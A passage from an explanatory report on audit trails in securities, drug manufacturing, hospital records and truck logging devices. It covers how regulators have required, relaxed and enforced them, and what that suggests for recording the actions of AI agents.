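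Some firms wanted a looser rule, like the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's (CFTC) 2017 rule, which requires "appropriate systems and controls" that ensure records are authentic and reliable. The SEC refused because it wanted "a specific and testable outcome". An examiner can choose a record, ask for its original version and see whether the firm can produce it. There is no equally simple test of whether controls are appropriate. One industry group objected that an audit trail is itself a technical prescription. The objection was partly right, since the rule specifies what the trail must contain, but firms can choose how to build it.

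The SEC changed the wording in response to other comments. Its first draft would have required firms to be able to recreate every intermediate version of a record. The SEC dropped this requirement and explained that the audit trail applies only to the final records that other rules require. For example, a broker's running list of trades may change all day, but the audit trail need only cover the finished daily record. Another commenter pointed out that automated processes often make changes, so the final rule requires a person's identity only "if applicable". If an AI agent edited a client's record, the firm would have to log the time and the change, but the rule would not explicitly require it to identify the agent.

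Rule 17a-4 also sets rules for access to records, which OpenTelemetry leaves to whoever runs the software. Firms must be able to produce records immediately, both in a form people can read and in one common software can search. Either a senior executive or an outside company must promise in writing to provide the records if regulators ask, so the regulator has a named contact even if a cloud company stores them.

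The storage system must check automatically that it saves records completely and accurately. That check can begin only once a record enters the system.

### Business on private phones

Brokers' employees bypassed the archives without tampering with them, by discussing business over WhatsApp, text message and personal email, which the archives did not collect.

The first major penalty in the SEC's campaign against this practice came in December 2021. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), staff at J.P. Morgan Securities often sent business messages on personal devices between at least January 2018 and November 2020, and the firm preserved none of them. The practice was firm-wide and not hidden within the firm. It extended to managing directors and other senior supervisors whose duties included enforcing the policy.

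The gap then affected other investigations. When the SEC sent subpoenas and document requests, the firm frequently did not search employees' personal devices. It acknowledged that this had kept evidence from SEC staff for long periods and, in some instances, permanently. The SEC concluded that the firm had violated its duties to preserve messages, produce records promptly and supervise its employees. The firm admitted the facts, paid $125 million and agreed to hire a consultant to review its policies. The CFTC (2021) ordered JPMorgan companies to pay another $75 million for related failures.

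The charges concerned messages that never reached the archive, so protecting the stored records better would not have helped. An examiner could have confirmed that every archived record was authentic without learning anything about the WhatsApp conversations. To discover that messages are missing, an examiner needs evidence from outside the archive, such as the other party's copy of a conversation, or a hint such as an active trader who rarely appears in the archive.

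Tamper-evident agent logs also miss activity that is never recorded, such as the flights an agent books through a web browser that emits no spans.

### The penalties and the change of policy

The investigation of JPMorgan led the SEC to examine other firms. By November 2024 it had charged more than 100 and imposed over $2 billion in penalties, its enforcement chief, Sanjay Wadhwa, said in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Enforcement Chief Doubles Down on Need for Texting Crackdown* (2024). More than 70 of those firms settled in the 2024 fiscal year. Wadhwa said that in setting penalties, the SEC considered the firm's size, how many messages were sent outside approved channels and how many people sent them.

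Firms could reduce their penalties by reporting their own violations. BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* describes an early 2025 round in which 12 firms paid over $63 million. Most paid between $4 million and $12 million, but one firm that had reported itself paid $600,000. The lower penalty gives firms a strong incentive to look for missing records, which an outside examiner would struggle to find alone.

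The SEC's final count was 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since the 2022 fiscal year, or about $24 million per action. One action can cover several firms, which probably explains why there are fewer actions than firms. Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* puts the two regulators' combined total at nearly $3.6 billion.

New leadership at the SEC then rejected the campaign. AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules* reports that enforcement slowed considerably and that the new chair, Paul Atkins, called the earlier approach "not the way a regulator should act". In April 2026 the SEC said in a release, reproduced in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), that these cases had identified no direct harm to investors. In the same release, quoted in Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement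 Results for FY 2025*, the SEC called these cases, along with some about cryptocurrency and the definition of a dealer, "a misallocation of Commission resources".

Brokers have asked for a narrower rule as well as gentler enforcement. SIFMA, their main trade association, argued in an October 2025 letter (SIFMA, 2025) that the settlements showed how hard it was to comply. SIFMA's *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today's Communications Practices* proposes that firms keep only client messages that substantively concern investment advice or transactions. It would also drop the "business as such" test and exempt trivial items such as emojis. In May 2026, the fund industry's association, ICI, made a similar request for investment advisers in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026).

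The SEC seems sympathetic, though the law firm Gibson Dunn notes that some people there may resist because the agency finished modernising the rule only in 2022. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that a proposal to clarify or remove "business as such" was on the agenda for October. No proposal appears to have followed by early December, so the broad duty still stands, though with much less enforcement.

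The complaint about vagueness is reasonable. A firm can't easily monitor its employees' own phones, and it shouldn't owe millions because an employee texted that a meeting had moved. But the lack of identified harm is weak evidence that the missing messages were harmless, because investigators couldn't read them. In 2021 the SEC described this loss of evidence as the harm.

An archive limited to client messages would also exclude conversations among traders. The 2021 announcement cited the 2013 foreign exchange scandal as an example of misconduct through unofficial channels, and much of that scandal involved traders at competing banks talking to one another.

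### Following an order from firm to firm

An archive at each firm is of limited use when an event involves hundreds of firms. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. SEC and CFTC staff took almost five months to publish a full account. Exchanges and brokers kept separate records in different formats, and no shared identifier showed which orders came from the same customer.

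In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which told the exchanges and FINRA, the body that supervises brokers, to build the CAT together. It covers shares and listed options, and follows each order from the customer's instruction to a trade or cancellation. A simplified set of reports for one order might look like this:

```
Broker A   new order   A-17   buy 1,000 shares for customer c-52
Broker A   route       A-17   to Broker B, routing ID R-903
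Broker B   accept      B-44   from Broker A, routing ID R-903
Broker B   route       B-44   to the exchange, routing ID R-118
Exchange   accept      X-60   from Broker B, routing ID R-118
Exchange   trade       X-60   1,000 shares
```

Each firm uses its own order number. Broker A and Broker B both report the routing ID R-903, and the database connects A-17 to B-44 by matching that ID along with the date, the stock and the names of the two firms. It connects B-44 to X-60 in the same way. A software trace instead relies on one identifier staying with a request from start to finish.

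Reporting each handover twice also helps reveal omissions. If Broker B forgets to report that it accepted the order, Broker A's report has no match and the database flags it. Both firms would have to leave out the handover to hide it. The check doesn't work for an event that only one firm sees, such as an instruction that Broker A receives and never passes on.

Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The database checks the format of the reports, tries to link them and returns errors by noon. Firms have until 8 a.m. on the third trading day to send corrections, and regulators get the corrected data by 8 a.m. on the fifth. Regulators can look at the uncorrected data sooner if something urgent happens.

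The exchanges' plan for the database defined the error rate as the percentage of reported events that did not fully and accurately reflect what had happened in the market. It set an initial ceiling of 5%, measured before corrections. An investigator tracing an order needs every event in its history to be accurate. If each event independently had a 5% chance of an error, only about 60% of orders with ten events would be free of errors (0.95¹⁰). With a 1% chance, about 90% would be.

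The definition is also stricter than the checks. Software can detect a missing field, a late report or an unmatched handover. But if Broker A reports a valid identifier for the wrong customer, every link may still work, and the event will count as correct until someone compares it with the broker's own records.

### Delay, cost and privacy

The CAT took far longer to build than planned. The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016, more than four years after adopting the rule. The first contractor missed the November 2017 date for exchanges to start reporting, and the exchanges replaced it in 2019 with a subsidiary of FINRA. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the flash crash.

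By 2024 the annual budget for the central system was roughly $250 million, not including what brokers spent preparing their reports. The project was difficult partly because the SEC decided what the database had to do, the exchanges had to build it, and the exchanges and brokers fought over who would pay. A 2023 funding plan charged brokers two-thirds of the cost and let the exchanges recover the remaining third from them too. A federal appeals court struck down that plan in July 2025, holding that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass on their whole share and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The ruling left the database running but without a settled way to pay for it.

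Privacy critics objected to the system's very purpose. A database that connects every order to a customer lets the government study the finances of millions of people it doesn't suspect of anything, and it attracts thieves. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in 2024 argued that this was an unconstitutional search and that Congress had never authorised it. Defenders replied that a manipulator can spread orders across several brokers, so regulators need a way to see that the orders come from one person.

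The SEC gradually reduced the personal data that firms had to send to the CAT. In 2020 it let them leave out social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for most individual investors' names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators can still use a coded identifier to follow a customer across brokers, then ask a broker for the name. This arrangement is close to the tiered access that Chan and colleagues recommend for records of AI agents. The CAT could probably have started this way, since linking orders requires a consistent identifier but not a name.

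### The proposal of November 2026

The SEC now wants to run the Consolidated Audit Trail itself. *SEC Eyes Direct Control of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in August that the agency was reviewing the arrangement after SIFMA and FINRA called for changes to funding and oversight. On 20 November the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

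The audit trail would continue under the SEC's proposal. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains that the SEC would take over ownership and operation from 29 exchanges and associations, and that Congress would fund the system. Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that SIFMA supports direct SEC control.

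Under the change, the agency that chooses what data to collect would also have to find the money for it, which should discourage it from asking for data it doesn't need. But Congress could cut the budget in any year, and government ownership is unlikely to satisfy people who object to the government having the data at all.

The CAT also leaves out futures, which fall under the CFTC. In their 2010 report on the flash crash, SEC and CFTC staff gave a central role to one fund's sale of 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. If the same crash happened again, investigators could follow the share orders across the market in a few days, but they would have to look elsewhere for the futures sale that helped start it.

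## Drug laboratories and hospitals: audit trails that could be switched off

In 2022 the SEC let brokers use an editable system that keeps an audit trail of every change. US drug makers had worked with a very similar arrangement since 1997, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a rule called 21 CFR Part 11. It let companies replace paper records and ink signatures with electronic ones, provided the electronic versions were as trustworthy.

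### What Part 11 asks of an audit trail

The current text, in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, sets these conditions for the trail:

- The computer generates it and stamps the time, independently of the operator.
- It covers every entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record.
- A change must not obscure what the record contained before.
- The company keeps the trail for at least as long as the record itself, and the FDA can inspect and copy it.

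If an analyst changes a tablet's recorded weight from 248 to 251 milligrams, an inspector must be able to find both numbers. On paper, the analyst would cross out the first number and leave it legible.

Other clauses limit access to authorised people and make them answerable for anything they do under their electronic signatures. But the audit trail clause doesn't require a reason for each change or require anyone at the company to read the trail.

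### The retreat of 2003

After Part 11 took effect, companies and the FDA argued for years about what it covered. The FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) summarises the complaints. Critics said some readings of the rule would restrict the technology it was meant to allow, cost far more than anyone had expected when the FDA drafted it, and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. The main points of dispute included audit trails, the storage and copying of records, the treatment of old systems, and validation (checking that a computer system does what its users need).

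In February 2003 the FDA withdrew five draft guidance documents and a guide to enforcement. In September it announced it did not intend to enforce Part 11's requirements on audit trails, validation, storage and copying while it re-examined the rule. Systems running before August 1997 could be excused from all of Part 11 if they met the FDA's other rules and the company had evidence that they were fit for use.

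The FDA kept enforcing the limits on access, the rules on signatures, and its older record-keeping rules, some of which forbid changes that obscure earlier entries. Beyond that, it recommended that companies decide whether they needed an audit trail by assessing the risk to the product and its records, and write down their reasons. It considered audit trails particularly appropriate where people create, change or delete regulated records as part of their normal work.

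The FDA also narrowed the set of records that Part 11 covered. Part 11 generally did not apply if a company used a computer only to print paper records and relied on the paper. This is sensible for a typed procedure, where the page contains everything that matters, but it suits laboratory instruments poorly because a printout may show the final result without the steps the analyst took to reach it. The exemption also gave companies a reason to keep relying on printouts if they wanted to avoid the cost of an audit trail.

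The relaxed enforcement was supposed to be temporary, and the FDA expected to start rewriting the rule. Its 2018 guidance still described the re-examination as pending, and the audit trail clause was still in the regulations in June 2026. The FDA had quickly relieved companies of an expensive requirement, but the written rule remained stricter than its enforcement.

### What the 2018 guidance added

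The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) addresses the problem by explaining how the agency applies its binding rules for making drugs, called current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). These rules already required complete records of all laboratory tests.

A drug company often can't keep only a printout of its data, because many instruments produce what the FDA calls dynamic records, which a user can reprocess. One example is a file from an infrared spectrometer, which identifies substances by the light they absorb. A printout may show only part of the spectrum and leave out the part that reveals a contaminant, so the company has to keep the original file.

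The guidance also says that whoever reviews a record under the manufacturing rules should review its audit trail at the same time, just as they would look at crossings-out on paper. Where the rules specify how often to review the data, the same schedule applies to the trail. For instance, the quality unit has to review production and laboratory data before it releases a batch, so it also has to review the associated trails by then. Otherwise, the company sets the schedule according to risk. This part of the guidance changed a good deal between the 2016 draft and the final version, according to *FDA Data Integrity and Compliance with CGMP Guidance for Industry finalised*.

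Several other recommendations address people who might want to get around the audit trail. The system administrator, who can alter files and settings, should not be someone responsible for the content of the records. Staff should not share a login for work that affects records, because the trail would then show that "lab" deleted a file but not which person did it. Instruments should save data after each step, so that an analyst can't see a bad result and abandon the run before the computer stores anything. If the company rejects a test result for a sound scientific reason, the result and the explanation should stay in the batch's record.

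### How a laboratory hides a failed test

The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) describes conduct that the FDA had cited in a growing number of warning letters since 2014. Laboratories had disabled audit trails, tested samples "unofficially", discarded results and failed to report tests that the product failed. Some batch records contained signatures from people who had not done the review, or described work that nobody had done.

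One of these practices, which the FDA calls "testing into compliance", is repeating a test until the product passes. Suppose a batch of tablets contains slightly too much of an impurity, but measurements vary enough that each test has a 20% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, a laboratory that runs up to five has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵). A complete record would also show the failures, so the analyst has to hide them.

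A common instrument for this kind of test is a liquid chromatograph, which separates a dissolved sample into its ingredients and draws each one as a peak. The size of a peak shows how much of the ingredient is present. In a hypothetical case, the limit for the impurity is 0.50%, and an inspector finds these two sets of records:

```
Audit trail of the chromatography software
09:04   audit trail disabled                         user: lab
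11:31   audit trail enabled                          user: lab
11:40   batch 4471 tested, impurity 0.47%            user: lab

Activity log of the instrument itself
09:10   injection 2208
09:38   injection 2209
10:06   injection 2210
10:34   injection 2211
11:40   injection 2212
```

The official record contains one test, which the batch passed. The instrument injected four other samples while the audit trail was off, and the laboratory has no results for them. The analyst may say they were routine equipment checks. But a balance in the same room may have printed a slip each time someone weighed out a sample, and five slips for batch 4471 would be hard to explain. The shared login makes it harder to find out who was responsible.

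The inspector caught this laboratory by comparing records that the analyst had not thought to alter together. The FDA mentions instrument communication logs among the trails that companies may need to review. Its inspectors also ask for documents that companies keep for other purposes, such as shipping records, because these can help reconstruct what happened. A laboratory that altered all these records consistently would be much harder to catch, which is one reason the FDA also invites people to report suspected falsification.

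Analysts can hide a failure without switching off the audit trail. Before a series of tests, a laboratory injects a standard solution several times to check that the chromatograph gives consistent readings. An analyst can also inject some of the batch being tested during this check, see whether it passes, and start the official test only if it does. The FDA therefore considers it a violation to use an actual sample in a trial run to disguise testing into compliance. A real sample used to check the instrument should come from a batch other than the one being tested and have well-established properties.

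An analyst can also turn a failed test into a pass without a second injection. Chromatography software lets a user redraw the baseline from which it measures peaks, which can make an impurity's peak look smaller. This is sometimes legitimate, but most analyses shouldn't need it regularly. Saving only the last version loses the evidence, so the FDA requires laboratories to keep every result. An audit trail can show the settings before and after each change.

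An audit trail, like the tamper-evident logs described earlier, can't expose a result that was false when it was first recorded. The reviewer has to notice that the balance was idle or the instrument never ran.

It is hard to say how common this is. The FDA reported in 2018 that it had "increasingly observed" violations involving data integrity, but it gave no totals. Some of the increase may have come from inspectors paying more attention to computers. Inspectors also don't choose factories at random, so even a full count of warning letters wouldn't reliably show what share of laboratories cheat.

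### Later guidance in the US and Europe

The FDA published its guidance later than several of its counterparts. Unger notes in *FDA's New Data Integrity Guidance* that the agency had been enforcing data integrity since the early 2000s, but the European Medicines Agency had issued questions and answers in August 2016 and the UK regulator had finalised its guidance in March 2018. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on revising Annex 11, the part of the EU's manufacturing rules that covers computer systems.

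In the US, the recent changes have mostly adjusted how companies apply Part 11. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, FDA guidance from September 2025 tells manufacturers to check software in proportion to the risk it poses. Under October 2024 guidance on clinical trials, data from a hospital's records fall under Part 11 only once they enter the systems of the company running the trial. If someone altered a patient's record before then, the company would have to depend on the hospital's audit log to find out.

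### What hospitals could do to their logs

US hospitals moved to electronic health records quickly after 2011, when the federal government began paying hospitals and doctors to use them. The payments had reached $13.5 billion by 2013. To qualify for them, a hospital needed software certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

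Electronic records also made some kinds of billing fraud easier. A doctor can copy yesterday's examination notes into today's record, and the hospital can then bill for an examination that never took place. Some systems produce pages of documentation when someone ticks a single checkbox, which can make a brief visit look like a thorough and more expensive one. ONC had commissioned recommended safeguards from the research organisation RTI International, which listed 60 detailed criteria, a third of them about audit logs.

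The department's inspector general then checked how many of these safeguards hospitals had. HHS OIG's *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013) reports a survey of 864 hospitals that had received the payments. The survey ran from October 2012 to January 2013 and had a 95% response rate. Investigators also visited eight hospitals and interviewed four software vendors.

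| What hospitals reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The audit log runs at all times | 96% |
| The hospital can delete the log | 44% |
| The hospital can disable the log | 33% |
| The hospital can edit the log | 11% |
| The log records when a user disables it | 61% |
| The log records how data were entered, such as by typing or pasting | 44% |
| The hospital analyses data from the log | 95% |

The hospitals said that only certain people, such as system administrators, could delete, disable or edit the log. That stops a doctor acting alone from covering up a false note, but it gives little protection if the hospital's management is behind the fraud. Deletion is probably the most serious of these powers, because it can wait until an investigator starts asking questions, while disabling the log takes planning ahead.

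All four vendors told the investigators that users could not disable the logs in their products, though one added that a programmer could. This is hard to reconcile with a third of hospitals reporting that they could disable their logs. Some of those hospitals may have used other vendors, or may have meant that their technical staff could do it with direct access to the system. HHS OIG relied on what hospitals and vendors reported and did not test the software, but hospitals had little reason to exaggerate their ability to tamper with records.

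Even an intact log often lacked the field that a fraud investigator needed. Every hospital recorded the user, date and time of an entry, but fewer than half recorded whether the user typed it or pasted it. When someone copied text, only 49% recorded its original author and time. Nian and colleagues' point about missing fields applies here, because an investigator cannot tell from any number of entries without these fields whether a doctor wrote a note about today's examination or copied yesterday's.

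Most hospitals let some outside organisations, such as insurers and auditors, see patients' records, but 96% of those hospitals did not let them see the audit logs, so an insurer could read a suspicious note but not see how it got into the record.

### Rules for the product and rules for the hospital

When the survey began, certified software had to include an audit log, but the log did not have to be running. HHS OIG recommended that the log run whenever anyone could view or update records. It suggested that either ONC require this of the software or the agency that runs Medicare require it of hospitals as a condition of payment.

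Both agencies agreed with the recommendation, but the Medicare agency left the work to ONC. ONC replied that it had no legal authority over how hospitals used software after certification. It was also unsure how to test that a log was "never not operational". A tester can show that a log works during a demonstration, but not that it will still be on a year later. *OIG 2-year-old EHR fraud recommendations not in place* (Federal Times, April 2016) reported that the department had not yet fully carried out the recommendations.

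The certification rules now cover several ways of weakening a log. *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2020) requires software to have logging on by default and, if logging can be turned off at all, to let only a limited set of users do so. *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2024) specifies that the software must also record whether the log is enabled or disabled, unless no user can disable it. An investigator can then at least see when a gap began and ended, as in the hypothetical drug laboratory.

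A shorter companion rule, *Auditing actions on health information*, adds that the software must not be able to change, overwrite or delete log entries, and must be able to detect whether someone has altered the log. Detection matters because some people, like the programmer the vendor mentioned, can reach the log without going through the software. According to *Auditing actions on health information* (2016), since September 2017 ONC has accepted a declaration from the developer instead of testing products against this rule. US regulators take a similar approach to the devices that record truck drivers' hours.

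ONC nearly removed these requirements. In December 2025, it proposed to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria, including all those on privacy and security. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), ONC reasoned that the criteria created needless work because they did not match what hospitals already had to do under HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy and security of health data.

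ONC was right that HIPAA overlaps with the certification criteria. For as long as a hospital uses software that holds patient data, HIPAA requires it to have ways to "record and examine activity" in that software. But *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))* notes that the rule doesn't specify which events to log or how long to keep the records. Without the certification criteria, each hospital would have had to negotiate those details with its vendor.

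The final rule, announced on 26 October 2026, was much milder. ONC removed 14 criteria and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter for investors, reports that ONC kept every privacy and security requirement, which would include the audit log rules, but dropped a requirement for "model cards" describing AI tools. Most of the changes take effect in late December, 60 days after publication (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

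### Who reads the log

A certified product comes with an audit log, but a hospital may switch it off or never check it for signs of fraud. The investigators visited eight hospitals and found no one using the log to look for fraud. Staff used it to catch colleagues looking up the records of celebrities or relatives, which is worthwhile but would not reveal inflated bills. In the survey, 46% of hospitals analysed their logs monthly and 26% only when they saw a need. The obstacles they cited were too few staff, poor training, a lack of instructions from vendors and difficulty interpreting the data. Hospitals also have little financial incentive to look for evidence that they have overcharged.

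Drug makers have a similar conflict of interest, since a failed batch costs them money. But under the manufacturing rules, a company that wants to release a batch cannot properly do so until its quality unit has reviewed the records, including the audit trail. A hospital, by contrast, can send out a bill without anyone having opened the log.

The drug rules don't guarantee a careful review, and the FDA has objected to signatures from people who had reviewed nothing. But even a false signature gives an inspector a specific person to question about a specific batch. If a log has no required reviewer, no one has to explain why a problem in it was missed.

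AI agents' records could fail at any of these points. OpenTelemetry's opt-in fields are like a hospital log that comes switched off. Recording these fields by default would help, as would logging whenever someone turns them off. Getting a person to read the records requires a rule that applies to the deployer rather than the software. For example, a bank might refuse to raise an agent's spending limit until a named employee of the deployer had checked a sample of the agent's past purchases against what customers had asked for.

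## Truck drivers' electronic logs: devices certified by their makers

Three months after ONC began accepting developers' declarations about their audit logs, US trucking regulators began relying on similar declarations from makers of the electronic logging devices (ELDs) that record drivers' hours. Under this system, called self-certification, a maker declares that its product meets a standard and nobody else tests it.

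Federal rules have limited truckers' hours since 1937, and drivers, their employers and their customers have circumvented the limits ever since, according to *'Data Driven' Review*, a review of a book on surveillance in trucking. Under eCFR's *Hours of Service of Drivers*, someone hauling goods may usually drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working period, then must take 10 hours off. Many drivers earn more by covering more miles, and with paper logs they could write down fewer hours than they drove. People often called these logs "comic books", according to Lockridge (2026) in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*.

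In 2012, Congress ordered a switch to electronic logs. The rule took effect in December 2017, and regulators began enforcing it on 1 April 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*. Some trucks with older recorders had until 2019 to switch. The rule still leaves some relevant driving unrecorded. Drivers who stay within 150 air miles of their base and finish within 14 hours need only simple time records. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) reaffirmed that trucks from before the 2000 model year are also exempt.

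### What the device records

An ELD connects to the truck's engine, so it can detect movement without the driver's help. The Code of Federal Regulations' *ELD data automatically recorded* lists eight things it must capture: the date, time, location, engine hours and miles, and the identities of the driver, the vehicle and the company that operates it (the carrier). The driver enters the rest, mainly whether time away from the wheel was work or rest. A day's log might look like this:

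```
06:00  on duty, not driving   entered by the driver
06:30  driving                recorded by the device
11:45  off duty               entered by the driver
12:30  driving                recorded by the device
18:15  off duty               entered by the driver
```

The two stretches of driving add up to 11 hours, so the driver has to stop at 18:15, although the 14-hour period runs until 20:00.

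Drivers can correct their entries and add notes. Their employer can propose corrections, but the driver must confirm them, and the device must keep the original entry. In general, nobody may shorten driving time that the device recorded automatically. These rules are similar to those for drug laboratories, but they offer more protection because the most important entries come from the engine.

The rule also requires the device to assign a trip to an "unidentified driver" if the truck moves while nobody is logged in. The carrier later has to assign the trip to someone or explain it. A driver's failure to log in is therefore visible in the records, unlike a developer's failure to instrument one of an AI agent's tools.

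However, the device cannot detect who is driving. It "automatically" records the driver's identity by copying the name on the account in use, much as a trace copies whatever name a deployer gave its agent.

A roadside inspector can receive the log over the internet or directly from the device, then open it in government software. The driver can also show the inspector a screen or a printout. To make these transfers work across hundreds of products, the government wrote existing voluntary standards into the regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Functional Specifications for All Electronic Logging Devices (ELDs)* lists specific versions, including USB 2.0 and version 1.2 of SOAP, a format for exchanging messages between programs. All makers therefore build to the same versions, but the government has to amend the regulation to adopt newer ones.

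### A register of promises

The final rule (Federal Register, 2015) makes the provider of a device responsible for certifying and registering it. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, keeps the public list of registered devices. FMCSA's detailed test procedures are "not binding" and exist to help providers with their own testing (*Electronic Logging Device (ELD) Test Plan and Procedures*, 2015). A company could therefore certify a device without running the government's tests, much as a software team can choose not to run OpenTelemetry's Weaver.

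Self-certification works reasonably well when customers can recognise a bad product and are harmed by it. A carrier that wants to obey the law has good reason to avoid an unreliable ELD. But a carrier that wants more driving hours may prefer, and even pay extra for, one that lets it alter the log. The people most exposed to tired truck drivers are other road users, who don't choose the device.

Software also changes after its maker certifies it. One device that FMCSA removed in May 2026 was listed with the model number "2.17.1 or up". The registration apparently covered versions that the provider had not yet written when it registered the device.

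### How drivers and providers cheat

One method uses a false co-driver. Two people who share a truck can take turns driving, each with a separate 11-hour limit. In the example above, someone could assign two more hours of evening driving to the account of a colleague who isn't in the truck. Both accounts would then show legal hours, and the engine data would be accurate. An inspector who looks in the cab may notice that the second driver is missing, but someone who reads only the file probably won't.

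FreightWaves' December 2025 article *Inside DOT's New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* describes a similar scheme, with "ghost" drivers managed from Lithuania. About three years earlier, a truck operating under that scheme killed three people in a crash near Williamsburg, Virginia. Inspectors told FreightWaves that they encountered ELD fraud on every shift.

Other methods alter the record of the driving itself, sometimes with the provider's help. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports the agency's allegation that some providers let carriers call a support line to have driving time erased and replaced with rest while the truck was still moving. The agency also alleges that some providers uploaded false logs during roadside inspections, and that others produced logs in which trucks travelled at up to 130 miles an hour, which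 made the driving time look shorter.

A truck travelling at 65 miles an hour takes ten hours to cover 650 miles. If a falsified log shows the trip taking five hours, an inspector can divide the distance by the time and get an implausible 130 miles an hour, because the rule requires the log to record both. A more careful forger would also alter the distance and location. The inspector would then need evidence from outside the device, such as fuel receipts or toll records, like the FDA inspectors who compare a laboratory's test results with its shipping records.

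It is worse for a provider to falsify logs than for a driver to lie on paper, because a false paper log covers one person's day, while a provider's support staff can falsify the records of every fleet that buys the product. This also defeats the rule that the original entry must survive, because the company responsible for preserving that entry is rewriting it.

### Revoked products under new names

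A group of trucking association executives complained of a "re-certification loophole" through which providers removed from the register reapplied under new business names, according to Trucknews' *FMCSA outlines new plan to stop ELD cheating*. The California Trucking Association also says the old system made it easier to register a revoked device again.

Public records can show the connections. CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) found that two of the devices removed in May, Dragon ELD and Action ELD, shared an address and ownership with Phoenix ELD, which FMCSA has also removed. Court documents and earlier reporting linked Phoenix to an alleged cheating scheme at a fleet of 200 trucks. Drivers there said in sworn declarations that an on-demand editing service routinely gave them extra hours.

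Separate companies may also sell the same underlying software. *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026) reports that researchers at the freight association NMFTA think dozens of registered devices may run on shared platforms. If one of those platforms allows illegal edits, removing a single brand leaves the other brands that use it on the market. Some of the companies selling them may not know about the flaw, since a company can put its name on software it didn't write.

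FMCSA introduced a new vetting process on 1 December 2025. According to CDLLife, staff now verify an applicant's contact information, technical specifications and pictures of the device, then compare the application with lists of active, inactive, revoked and pending products. They sort applications into four categories, from approved to denied, and can ask for more documents. This should stop the simplest attempts to return to the register, but a company that changed its name and address could still pass unless someone also compares the software.

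Lockridge (2025) pointed out in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* that the process also did not include independent testing. FMCSA now reviews the application more closely, but the maker still certifies the device.

### How many devices the regulator removed

The pace of removals has risen sharply:

| Period | Devices removed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 38, over 80% more than in 2024 | FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026) |
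| January 2025 to 20 May 2026 | 79 | FMCSA (2026) |
| 12 November 2026 | 133, of which providers withdrew 12 themselves | Lockridge |

FMCSA therefore revoked or removed at least 200 devices between January 2025 and November 2026, not counting the 12 withdrawals. FreightWaves reports a much larger total of 308 revoked by December 2025. That total is hard to reconcile with the annual figures, and it may include products that providers withdrew over the years.

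These numbers count the bad products the agency found, but they are a poor measure of how much cheating goes on. A removed device might run in thousands of trucks or in none. A revocation also doesn't prove fraud, since a device can fail the technical requirements without anyone having falsified a log. FMCSA's May bulletin names 12 devices and cites the same minimum requirements for all of them, without specifying which requirements each device failed.

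Revocation also puts much of the burden on the carriers that bought the device. They get up to 60 days to replace it and have to use paper logs or other logging software in the meantime. After that, inspectors should treat a truck with the revoked device as having no ELD and order the driver off the road. A carrier that bought the device in good faith faces the same deadline as one that bought it to cheat. The provider can return to the list if it corrects every deficiency.

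The American Trucking Associations, the main industry group, published a plan in November 2026 to replace self-certification with independent testing. Lockridge reports that three of the plan's six recommendations might not need new regulations. Canada already requires independent certification. Transport Canada's *List of electronic logging devices* has 106 entries, each with a certification number.

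Independent tests would probably keep out devices that never met the specification. They would be less effective against a support line that edits logs after the sale, because a provider can submit a compliant version for testing and offer the editing service later. ONC had the same worry about certifying that a hospital's log was always on. A regulator could also buy devices anonymously, or keep a copy of each log collected at the roadside and compare it with the one the carrier produces months later to detect edits made in between.

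### Better compliance without fewer crashes

In 2015 the Department of Transportation predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether these benefits occurred, using crash records and about four million roadside inspections.

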